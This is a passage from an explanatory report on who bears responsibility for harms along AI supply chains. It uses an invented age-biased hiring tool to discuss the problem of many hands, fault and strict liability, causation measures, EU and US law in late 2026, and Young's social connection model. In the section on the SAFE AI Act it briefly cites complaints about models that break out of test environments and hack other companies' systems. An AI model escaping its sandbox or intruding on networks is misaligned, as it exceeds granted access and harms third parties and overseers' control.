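# Structural responsibility for harms across the AI supply chain

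## The links of the AI supply chain and the problem of many hands

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations and people that produce, supply and run an AI system. Few companies now build one alone. People in one country label the data, one company rents out the chips and data centres, another trains a large model, and others adapt that model and sell it to a hospital, a bank or an employer. When the finished system harms someone, it is often hard to hold any one of them responsible, because each did only part of the work, most broke no rule, and each can blame someone else.

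Structural responsibility concerns who owes what in cases like this. Writers have defended four main answers. Some hold that whoever caused the harm should compensate for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a duty to reform it. Others blame the powerful participants in particular, and still others derive each party's duties from its role. Which answer is convincing depends partly on who does what in the chain, who pays whom, and how much each party can find out about the others.

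### From data workers to job applicants

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one party upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They searched news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted a network of about 9,700 actors from some 13,000 documents. The network looks more like a web than a line, because a company can be upstream of some parties and downstream of others. It maps organisations, so individuals who label data appear only through their employers, if at all.

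In an invented example, a large employer buys a hiring tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and passes the highest scorers on to a recruiter. A specialist firm made the tool by taking a general-purpose model and training it further on CVs that people had rated. The raters work for a contractor in Nairobi, and all the computing runs in a rented cloud. After a year, it emerges that applicants over fifty reach the recruiter about a third as often as equally qualified younger ones. This arrangement of firms is ordinary. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that more than 250 commercial AI tools now serve human resources departments, and that vendors assemble modern hiring systems from CV readers, ranking algorithms and scoring models that different companies control.

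Data workers label, rate, write or filter the data on which companies train and test AI. In the example, they follow the specialist firm's instructions to compare CVs with job advertisements, mark each CV strong or weak, and pass on their ratings. They see the instructions and the next CV in the queue, but nobody tells them which employers will use the result. Clients pay the contractor, which pays the workers. Real contractors include Scale AI, Mercor and Sama. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) observes that AI companies often outsource such work to low-paid and insecure workers in poorer countries, where weaker labour and privacy law lowers the cost.

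A compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, rents out the processing power, storage and network capacity that other companies use to train and run models. It depends in turn on the companies that design and make chips. Its customers may sit at several points of the same supply chain. In the example, the model developer, the specialist firm and the employer all pay the same cloud company. That company can see how much capacity each account uses, but it has no particular reason to know that one of its customers is sorting job applicants.

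The model developer trains the general-purpose model. It may release the whole model for others to download, but often it sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and get answers back. Customers pay according to the requests they make. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer understands the model's limitations and known ways of failing, but does not know how anyone will use it.

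The specialist firm in the example is a fine-tuner, an organisation that trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose. It buys ratings from Nairobi and access from the model developer, and sells the employer a subscription. Firms in this middle position are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, as Reed and colleagues point out, and yet they do the customising for the settings where harm happens. (Reed and colleagues call them deployers. The EU's AI Act keeps that word for the organisation that puts a system to use.)

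The employer is the deployer in this second and more common sense. It chooses the vendor, configures the tool and sets the score an applicant needs. Its subscription indirectly pays for nearly everything upstream. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, employers often receive high-level summaries from vendors instead of detailed documentation and cannot inspect the algorithms, though they bear the legal liability.

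The far end of the chain consists of the recruiter, who uses the tool, and the applicants, whom the employer screens with it. Reed and colleagues call people like the applicants "recipients", meaning those who experience the action of an AI system without having had any part in producing it. Applicants are not party to any contract in the chain. They can complain or contest a decision, but they have no access to the scoring method, and some do not know that software is screening them.

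Goods move downstream in this picture, while money moves upstream. Information also moves upstream, since companies there may use customers' data to improve their models. Attard-Frost and Widder (2024), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, prefer the term "value chains" for this reason. They object that accounts of "supply chains" mostly follow data and software in one direction and leave out the energy, water and minerals behind them. This criticism is fair to make of the narrower accounts, but it does not apply to a supply chain in the broad sense, which includes loops and physical inputs.

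### Software services and physical parts

AI components are much harder to remove and test than a car part such as a brake pad, and their suppliers can often alter them after sale. A carmaker owns the brake pads it buys once they are delivered. If one fails, an engineer can take it off the car and test it, and the manufacturer cannot alter it remotely.

Testing is difficult because of the way the components combine. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare physical parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour wherever they go, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. They model the chain as a directed graph in which each node *v* is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from *u* to *v* when someone made *v* out of *u*. A function *h* attached to each node describes how its maker produced it. The ancestors of *v* are all the components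 behind it, however many steps back. The chain is non-modular at *v* if a different set of functions for *v* and its ancestors would have produced a component that behaves identically. Someone who has only the finished hiring tool then cannot work out from its behaviour what the raters, the model developer and the fine-tuner each contributed. This definition of non-modularity is rather weak, since many complicated products would meet it. In practice, tracing the contributions depends heavily on records, which let an investigator rule out most of the possible histories. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, find few standards for keeping such records across company boundaries.

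The supplier keeps control because it sells software as a service. When someone applies for a job in the example, the employer's system sends the CV to the fine-tuner, whose software sends it on to the model developer's servers in the compute provider's data centre. A score travels back the same way. Nothing is permanently transferred, and the process repeats for each applicant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this flow of data ties the parties together, and that the route can differ from one request to the next, depending on what each system detects in its input. Providers also write the contracts, mostly on take-it-or-leave-it terms. They reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for the consequences of its use.

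So a model developer could update its model and unintentionally lower the scores of people with long careers. The fine-tuner and the employer would have done nothing new and might not notice the change. They might also be unable to undo it, because some upstream changes cannot be corrected downstream. Hopkins and colleagues call this dispersed control. The problem is less severe when the developer has released the whole model, since a fine-tuner can then keep a fixed copy. But the developer then loses most of its ability to correct faults after release.

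### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about the modern state. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her account to machine learning. It repeats her observation that companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions, and that different groups of engineers write separate modules on top of code from elsewhere.

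The "problem of many hands" can refer to two problems. In the first, somebody is to blame but outsiders lack the evidence to tell who. In the second, people can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem in this second way, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book. Better records would help a great deal with the first problem but might do nothing for the second, which would remain even with perfect evidence.

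An example with invented figures shows how the hiring tool could produce both. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and equally qualified applicants average 60 if they are under fifty and 56 if they are over. The fine-tuner tests the tool with a pass mark of 50. About 84% of the younger group and 73% of the older group pass, so older applicants pass at 86% of the younger rate, which the fine-tuner judges tolerable. The employer has thousands of applicants for each post, so it sets the mark at 80. Now 2.3% of the younger group and 0.8% of the older group pass, and the ratio falls to 36%, although the four-point gap in average scores is unchanged. The fine-tuner did not know what pass mark the employer would use, and the employer did not know about the gap. Sharma and Molamohammadi likewise argue that, in real systems, a CV reader that shows no bias in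 isolation can still contribute to discrimination once a vendor combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks people give up on individual responsibility too soon. He defends the standard view that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. The Nairobi contractor might say that another contractor would have taken the job, and this may well be true. But every other contractor could say the same, and if the excuse worked for each of them, nobody would be responsible. Thompson concedes, however, that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm can be larger than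 their faults add up to.

His cases concern organisations, which usually have somebody at the top with authority over the rest. Cobbe and colleagues stress that typically nobody controls the whole AI supply chain, and that its members may not even know of one another, let alone have decided to work together. It is doubtful whether such a group is the kind of collective that can be held responsible.

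### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see the rest of its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may have no way of finding out who is involved beyond one or two steps. They present this as a general observation and do not measure it, so the number of steps is best read as a rule of thumb.

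The horizon limits what a company can know about both earlier and later links in the chain. A model developer cannot foresee the many ways customers will use its model, and an employer cannot examine how the developer trained it. This matters for any rule that requires companies to assess risks in advance, because a sound assessment requires knowing how the system was made and the setting in which it will be used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both.

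Hopkins and colleagues formalize this idea. If the maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* steps back, the maker cannot see how earlier ancestors interact. Suppose the contractor in Nairobi rates chatbot answers for the model developer and CVs for the fine-tuner. The habits of one group of raters then enter the hiring tool twice. The employer, which sees only one step back, knows about the fine-tuner but not the contractor.

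Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation that finally uses a system may not see its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' work and appear only in use, as the age gap did at the higher pass mark. These reasons do not carry equal moral weight, because a supplier that withholds what it knows has chosen to do so, as has a customer who never asks.

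The employer can count how many applicants over fifty get through even if it cannot see upstream past its horizon, provided that it holds the applicants' data. (Sharma and Molamohammadi note that recruitment platforms sometimes keep the data and need not share it.) The count would reveal the harm but not its source. That may be enough to stop the harm, since the employer could lower the pass mark or switch the tool off.

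### Who suffers, and who must answer

The rejected applicants are among the most visible victims, the people subjected to an AI system. People inside the chain also suffer harm. A data worker in Nairobi may have low pay or an insecure contract even if the hiring tool works perfectly and treats every applicant fairly. Other harms affect society at large. Hopkins and colleagues list environmental damage, declining trust and homogenisation among the effects on whole systems. Homogenisation occurs when many companies build on the same few models and repeat the same mistakes. If most large employers bought tools that shared a model, an older applicant might get the same low score from all of them.

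The three groups have very different ways to complain. The data worker has a contract with the contractor, but not with the wealthier companies downstream. The applicant's claim, if any, is against the employer named in the job advertisement. Society at large has no contract with anyone and has to rely on regulators and legislators. One harm can also lead to another. A contractor that hurries its raters wears them out and probably gets worse ratings, which then count against applicants.

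What any of these people can demand depends on what "responsible" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two uses of the question "What is a person responsible for?" When asked after something has gone wrong, the question concerns backward-looking responsibility, which is about fault and leads to blame and punishment. When asked about a parent or a doctor, it is usually about duties. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about a better state of affairs, regardless of who was at fault before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* notes that most philosophers writing about group responsibility have meant the backward-looking kind, and that interest in the forward-looking kind has grown only recently.

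In the hiring case, backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility can fall on different parties. The fine-tuner knew of the gap and sold the tool anyway, so it might be the one that should compensate a fifty-four-year-old woman whom the tool rejected last spring. That responsibility is backward-looking. Someone should also make sure that the tool treats next spring's applicants fairly, which is a forward-looking responsibility. If the fine-tuner has since gone bankrupt, this duty may pass to the employer or the model developer, without implying that either was at fault.

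Thompson proposes that organisations name particular people in advance to watch for structural defects and either correct them or recommend changes, which he calls prospective design responsibility. Assigning the task in advance also makes it clear afterwards whom to blame if the overseers neglect it. In the hypothetical chain, nobody was assigned to count results by age, so the rejected applicants have to look for a cause. If the employer and the fine-tuner had agreed that the fine-tuner would do this count every month, the fine-tuner could not have skipped it and then pleaded ignorance.

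## The view that whoever caused the harm should pay

The oldest answer to the rejected applicants is that whoever caused their rejection should compensate them. This is the liability model, which holds identified agents responsible for a harm they caused, so that others may blame them, punish them or make them pay. Iris Marion Young thought the model a poor guide to structural injustice, but even she regarded it as indispensable to a legal system.

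The most obvious merit of this view is that it compensates victims. The fifty-four-year-old woman whom the tool turned down last spring may have lost wages, which money can replace. If nobody pays her, she bears the loss, although she had less to do with it than anyone else. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on their goodwill or on a regulator knowing what to look for.

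A less practical argument is that holding people liable respects them, because it presumes that they could have acted better and can answer for what they did. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", contrasted resenting people for what they have done with treating them as a problem to manage, and liability is closer to resentment. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988) that people who take the credit when things turn out well should also take responsibility when they turn out badly. The fine-tuner collects its subscription while the tool picks good candidates, so it cannot fairly disown the tool when the tool picks unfairly. It is debatable whether these arguments apply to companies as well as people, but Honoré's probably applies better, since companies certainly take the gains.

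Courts can also enforce liability. They can hear a company's side, order it to hand over documents, and seize its assets if it refuses to pay. A moral duty to improve the supply chain has no comparable enforcement unless a legislature provides it.

### Fault, strict and product liability

Under fault liability, the applicant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused her a loss of a kind that the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for deciding whether a defendant fell short. If a precaution would cost *B*, and skipping it creates a probability *P* of a harm of size *L*, then skipping it is careless when *B* is less than *P* times *L*. The employer in the hiring example would do badly by this standard, because it could have taken an afternoon to count how many successful applicants were over fifty.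 The fine-tuner has a better defence, because it tested the tool at a pass mark of 50 and got a result that it could call tolerable.

Defendants generally do not have to pay for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, and writers disagree about how much AI harm this excuses. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This stricter view seems right for the hiring tool. Nobody could have predicted which applicants would lose out, but age discrimination is one of the first things a careful vendor would look for.

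In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) makes a similar point by comparing a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The developer weights the die but does not choose any particular throw. Hilbert would therefore judge the developer by what it knew, or should have known, about rare harmful outputs. He extends this to everyone whose decisions shaped the output, and grades each party's responsibility by how specifically it intended that output and how well it could foresee the harm.

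Strict liability drops the question of carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for what the tiger does, however good the cage was. Product liability is a narrower form of it, under which a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect. (For defects of design, American courts often require her to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which brings back much of the argument about fault.)

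### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, the loss should usually fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so whenever it is worthwhile. The economist Steven Shavell compared the main rules mathematically in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). If a company spends *x* on care and a harm of size *L* happens with probability *p(x)*, the expected total cost is *x + p(x)L*, and the best level of care minimises this sum.

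Suppose the fine-tuner can choose between three levels of testing, with these invented figures:

| Testing before sale | Cost of testing | Chance of a $1 million harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Basic | $30,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Exhaustive | $90,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $110,000 |

Under strict liability, the fine-tuner bears the total cost in the last column and chooses basic testing. Under fault liability, with basic testing as the legal standard, it makes the same choice, since it would pay $30,000 instead of an expected $200,000. The two rules produce equal care, but under fault liability the applicants, rather than the fine-tuner, bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm.

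The liability rule also affects whether the fine-tuner sells the tool at all. Suppose the tool earns $60,000 before any of these costs, and nobody else gains from it. Under fault liability, the fine-tuner clears $30,000 and sells it. Under strict liability, it would lose $20,000, so it doesn't sell. Strict liability gives the better result because the tool costs more than it is worth. But in a supply chain, an employer that knows the fine-tuner will pay for everything has less reason to check its own pass mark. Where both sides can take care, Shavell's analysis therefore supports combining strict liability with a defence that applies when the other side was careless.

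Strict liability can also fail to make a firm run tests if the firm can't afford to pay for the harm it causes, which Shavell later called the judgment-proof problem. If the fine-tuner has only $100,000 to lose, skipping the tests exposes it to an expected bill of 20% of $100,000, or $20,000. That is less than the basic test costs, so it will skip the tests even under strict liability. Since many firms in the middle of the chain are small, this is a real argument for placing some of the liability on larger companies upstream, or for compulsory insurance.

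The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would place responsibility on frontier developers. It argues in the findings of a model bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that these developers are best placed to prevent harm, because they have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Tsalidis (2026) drafted a companion bill for the institute, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Tsalidis adds in the findings that such harm could be too large for any victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure.

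This argument is convincing for faults inside the model and for catastrophes, but much less so for the hiring tool. The model developer could test for age bias, but it would have to do so for every use a customer might think of. The fine-tuner knows that its product scores CVs and can test it on them. The employer can change the pass mark at no cost. But if the developer's update lowers the scores of people with long careers, the developer is the obvious party to reverse it. Which party can prevent a harm most cheaply depends on what went wrong, so a rule that picks one party in advance will sometimes pick the wrong one.

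The employer had the cheapest remedy but did not know that it needed one. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff partly anticipated this problem in a 1972 article, "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts". They proposed assigning the loss to the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. In the hiring example this is probably the fine-tuner, because it could have added a sentence to the manual, at almost no cost, warning every customer that the gap matters more at high pass marks.

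When a rule places liability on the wrong company, companies could in theory use contracts to move it to the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but they often sign whatever the stronger party drafted. The Future of Life Institute reports that frontier developers routinely disclaim liability and shift it downstream, which is consistent with what Cobbe, Veale and Singh reported about providers' standard terms.

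### But-for causation and degrees of responsibility

A claimant also has to connect the defendant to the harm. Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which a party caused a harm if it would not have happened but for that party's act or failure to act. The test works well for one careless driver and one pedestrian, but it can give odd results when several parties are involved.

Suppose the model developer, the fine-tuner and the employer each skip a check on results by age, and any one of the checks would have prevented the harm to applicants. All three are therefore but-for causes, and none of them can escape responsibility by pointing out that the others could have caught the problem. However, the but-for test does not determine how much each should pay.

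Suppose instead that the fine-tuner bought ratings from two contractors, that both batches marked down long careers, and that either batch alone would have made the tool just as unfair. By the but-for test neither contractor caused the harm, although there would have been no harm if both had supplied good ratings. Courts generally reject this result and treat both as causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, justified this in 1985 by counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each bad batch belongs to such a set, together with everything else that went into the tool except the other batch.

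The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern quantified the difference between these cases in "Responsibility and Blame" (2004). A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that is not a cause at all gets zero. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one remaining supporter, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

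In the case of the three missing checks, each firm already makes the difference, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the case of the two datasets, the first contractor's ratings become decisive only if the second contractor's are replaced with good ones. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each contractor has a degree of 1/2.

These degrees are not shares of the damages, since they add up to 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. To split the damages by this method, a court would have to divide each degree by the total, which gives each firm a third and each contractor a half. If ten contractors had each supplied a dataset bad enough to ruin the tool, the formula would give each a degree of only 1/10. Companies could then reduce their responsibility by making sure that many others were doing the same thing. This consequence is troubling, and it comes close to the excuse Dennis Thompson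 rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway.

Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame partly deals with this. It averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations that the party thought possible. Suppose a contractor knowingly delivers bad ratings and believes there is a 20% chance that the other set is bad too. Its degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.9. The possibility that the other set is bad reduces the contractor's blame only slightly because the contractor thought it unlikely. The reduction would be larger if the contractor had expected the other set to be bad, so the objection remains for practices that everyone in an industry knows to be common.

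Both measures concern what made the tool unfair, but the woman of fifty-four must also show that the unfairness harmed her. In the earlier example, with a pass mark of 80, about 8 in every 1,000 older applicants got through, and about 23 would have done so without the gap. The gap therefore kept out about 15 of the 992 people the tool rejected, so the chance that it kept out any given one of them is about 1.5%. Civil courts normally require a probability of more than half. If the employer kept the scores, they could narrow the search to people just below the mark, but the gap was an average and may have been larger for some applicants than for others. Even a pass would only have put her CV in front of a recruiter. A court could therefore be almost certain that the tool harmed older applicants as a group and still find that no individual had proved her case.

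### Legal tools for many causes

Courts and legislatures have dealt with similar problems involving chemicals, drugs and nuclear power. One long-standing tool is joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect her whole loss from any liable party. Suppose a court values an applicant's loss at $90,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the fine-tuner, 30% to the employer and 10% to the model developer. If each party owed only its own share and the fine-tuner were bankrupt, she would get $36,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from the employer. The employer can then seek a contribution from the developer. That would be $9,000 if the developer owes only its own share, or $22,500 if the court divides the bankrupt firm's share between the other two in proportion to their fault.

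Joint liability moves the risk of a defendant's bankruptcy from the victim to the solvent defendants. This seems fair between an applicant and a careless employer, but less fair to a company that has a tenth of the fault and pays all the damages. Hilbert would use joint liability when contributions cannot be separated and otherwise divide the damages by fault. Joint liability applies only to parties that a court has already found liable, so it does not help with losses for which nobody is liable. Contracts can also undo the contribution claim. If the developer's terms oblige the fine-tuner or the employer to cover its legal costs and damages, the cost returns to them. Tsalidis's bill would stop this for catastrophic harm by voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026).

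Shifting the burden of proof to the company deals with missing evidence, because the company has the records. Hilbert recommends presuming that a system was defective if it causes harm of a foreseeable kind. The company could rebut this by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. EU equality law already has a similar rule for job applicants, under which an employer must prove that there was no discrimination once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume it. This rule may well be the best tool that the rejected applicants have, and they don't need to understand the model to use it. But it typically applies only to the employer, which must then try to recover its money from suppliers whose contracts disclaim liability.

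Market-share liability is for victims who know which product harmed them but not who made it. The California Supreme Court introduced it in 1980 for women who fell ill decades after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, so the court held each company liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills. In the hiring chain, the responsible company is usually easier to identify, since the employer knows its vendor and the vendor knows its model developer. Market-share liability could apply to the rating contractors if the fine-tuner had mixed their work together and kept no records. A contractor that supplied 60% of the ratings would then pay 60% of the damages. This is fair only if all the contractors' ratings were about equally bad, as all the companies' DES was equally dangerous, and human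 ratings vary much more than pills do.

Pooled funds depart furthest from the idea that whoever caused the harm should pay. The US Superfund law of 1980 taxed oil and chemical companies to fund the cleanup of toxic waste sites. It also made polluters liable, often for the whole cost of a site unless they could prove that their part of the harm could be separated. Hilbert proposes Superfund as one model for AI supply chains, and also mentions the tax on each vaccine dose that finances compensation for vaccine injuries and the insurance pool to which American nuclear operators must contribute. Roughly 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

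A similar levy on AI companies could reach the compute provider, which is unlikely to be liable under any rule based on fault or defects. It could pay for the treatment of data workers whose work has made them ill, and even for environmental damage, which may have no individual claimant. However, a flat levy costs careful and careless companies the same, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Somebody also has to decide which losses qualify. An official can check a hospital bill fairly easily, but it is much harder to value a 1.5% chance of having lost a place on a shortlist. Hilbert presents such funds as a complement to fault-based liability, which seems the right role for them.

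### European and American law in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and extends the EU's rules on defective products to software. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) cites a recital that counts developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. Companies that sell a product under their own brand also count as manufacturers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own name will therefore be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money that the agents lose. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market is also liable as a manufacturer.

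According to a European Parliament summary, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. In the hiring chain, the fine-tuner is clearly a manufacturer, and the model developer is probably the manufacturer of a component. The employer is probably neither, since changing a pass mark that the vendor made adjustable is hardly a substantial modification. The rating contractor may escape liability, because the directive does not treat information as a product, and a file of ratings looks more like information than software. It is also doubtful whether renting out computing power would count. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the result.

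The directive suits software services better than the old rules did. Manufacturers used to have a defence if the defect appeared only after sale. Now they remain responsible while they control the software. They can be liable for both faulty updates and missing security updates (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). They cannot exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. However, a small software firm can agree with the maker of the final product that the maker will not seek repayment from it.

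The rules on evidence may matter most. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but can rely on several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

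But this does little for the rejected applicants, because the directive doesn't cover their kind of loss. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If a hospital used the same model to prioritise emergency patients, and a defect delayed someone's treatment, the patient could sue both the fine-tuner and the developer. A woman who loses a job because of her age cannot use the directive unless the experience makes her clinically ill. The directive does little for the raters in Nairobi either. Low pay is not damage from a defective product, and a rater who becomes depressed after months of reading violent material was harmed by the job, so the rater has at best a claim against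 the contractor.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. The rules apply to products put on the market or into service after that date, so courts will keep applying the old rules to older systems for some years. Not every state will be ready. Austria finished consulting on its draft law on 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Claimants generally cannot rely on a directive alone against a private company, so an Austrian victim may have to ask judges to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

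The AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to the applicants. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, for any loss that law recognised. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved a company's fault, courts could in many cases have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission's announcement gave discrimination by a recruitment tool as an example. Each applicant would still have had to show that the output harmed her, so the 1.5% problem would have remained.

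The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. This is not much of an answer to someone seeking compensation, since the AI Act gives companies duties according to their roles but gives victims no right to damages. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain, with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

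In the United States, three members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

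The SAFE AI Act's clause fits some harms much better than others. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network has plainly acted against a third party. It is less clear that a model has done so when a customer asks it to score an applicant, receives a low score and then rejects the applicant. Even on a generous reading, the clause would apply only to the model developer, which in the hiring example did not know about the age gap or the pass mark.

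## The view that all who take part share a duty to reform

If the employer of the raters in Nairobi keeps to the contract and pays the going rate, nobody has broken a rule and the raters may have no one to sue, yet their long hours for very little money may still be an injustice. Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for situations like this one. It holds that everyone who contributes to an injustice shares a duty to reform, even those who have done nothing blameworthy.

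Young set out most of the argument in lectures and articles from 2003 onwards, with the clothing industry as her main example. She died in August 2006, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and her fullest account of the model, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out in 2011.

### A supply chain for clothes

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) uses research by Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman to describe how the American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines. The store ordered through an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among small factories, and the factories gave some of it to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The garment makers' wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price.

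Each firm in such a chain presses the next for low prices and prompt delivery. The big brands usually make large profits, while small subcontractors face much harder competition and are often close to insolvency. Their employees typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in the busy season, and those who try to form a union risk losing their jobs or worse.

When activists complained about these conditions in the 1990s, the brands replied that they did not run the factories. Factory owners could say that raising wages would drive buyers elsewhere, and governments of poor countries could say that they had to compete for investment and could not afford proper inspections. Young (2004) accepts much of this in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*. She does not excuse owners who beat workers or refuse them toilet breaks, but she thinks many owners do have few options, so punishing one of them would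 change little. For each factory that shuts down, she expects two more to open somewhere else, though she offers no figures for this.

The Nairobi contractor could offer the same defence as the factory owners, but the pressure in the hiring chain probably comes from a different place. In clothing, the brands at the downstream end are the strongest firms, and they put pressure on all the firms upstream. The strongest firms in the hiring example may well be the cloud company and the model developer, which sell to the fine-tuner on terms they set. The fine-tuner has to pay them and still keep its subscription cheap enough for employers, so the price of ratings may be one of the few costs it can push down.

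### Injustice without a culprit

According to Young, structural injustice exists when many people's actions, combined through institutions, leave large groups constantly at risk of being dominated or of lacking what they need to develop and use their abilities. The same processes enable other people to dominate or give them access to abundant resources. Young distinguishes this from an individual's wrongful act and from a deliberately repressive state policy. Structural injustice arises as people and organisations pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

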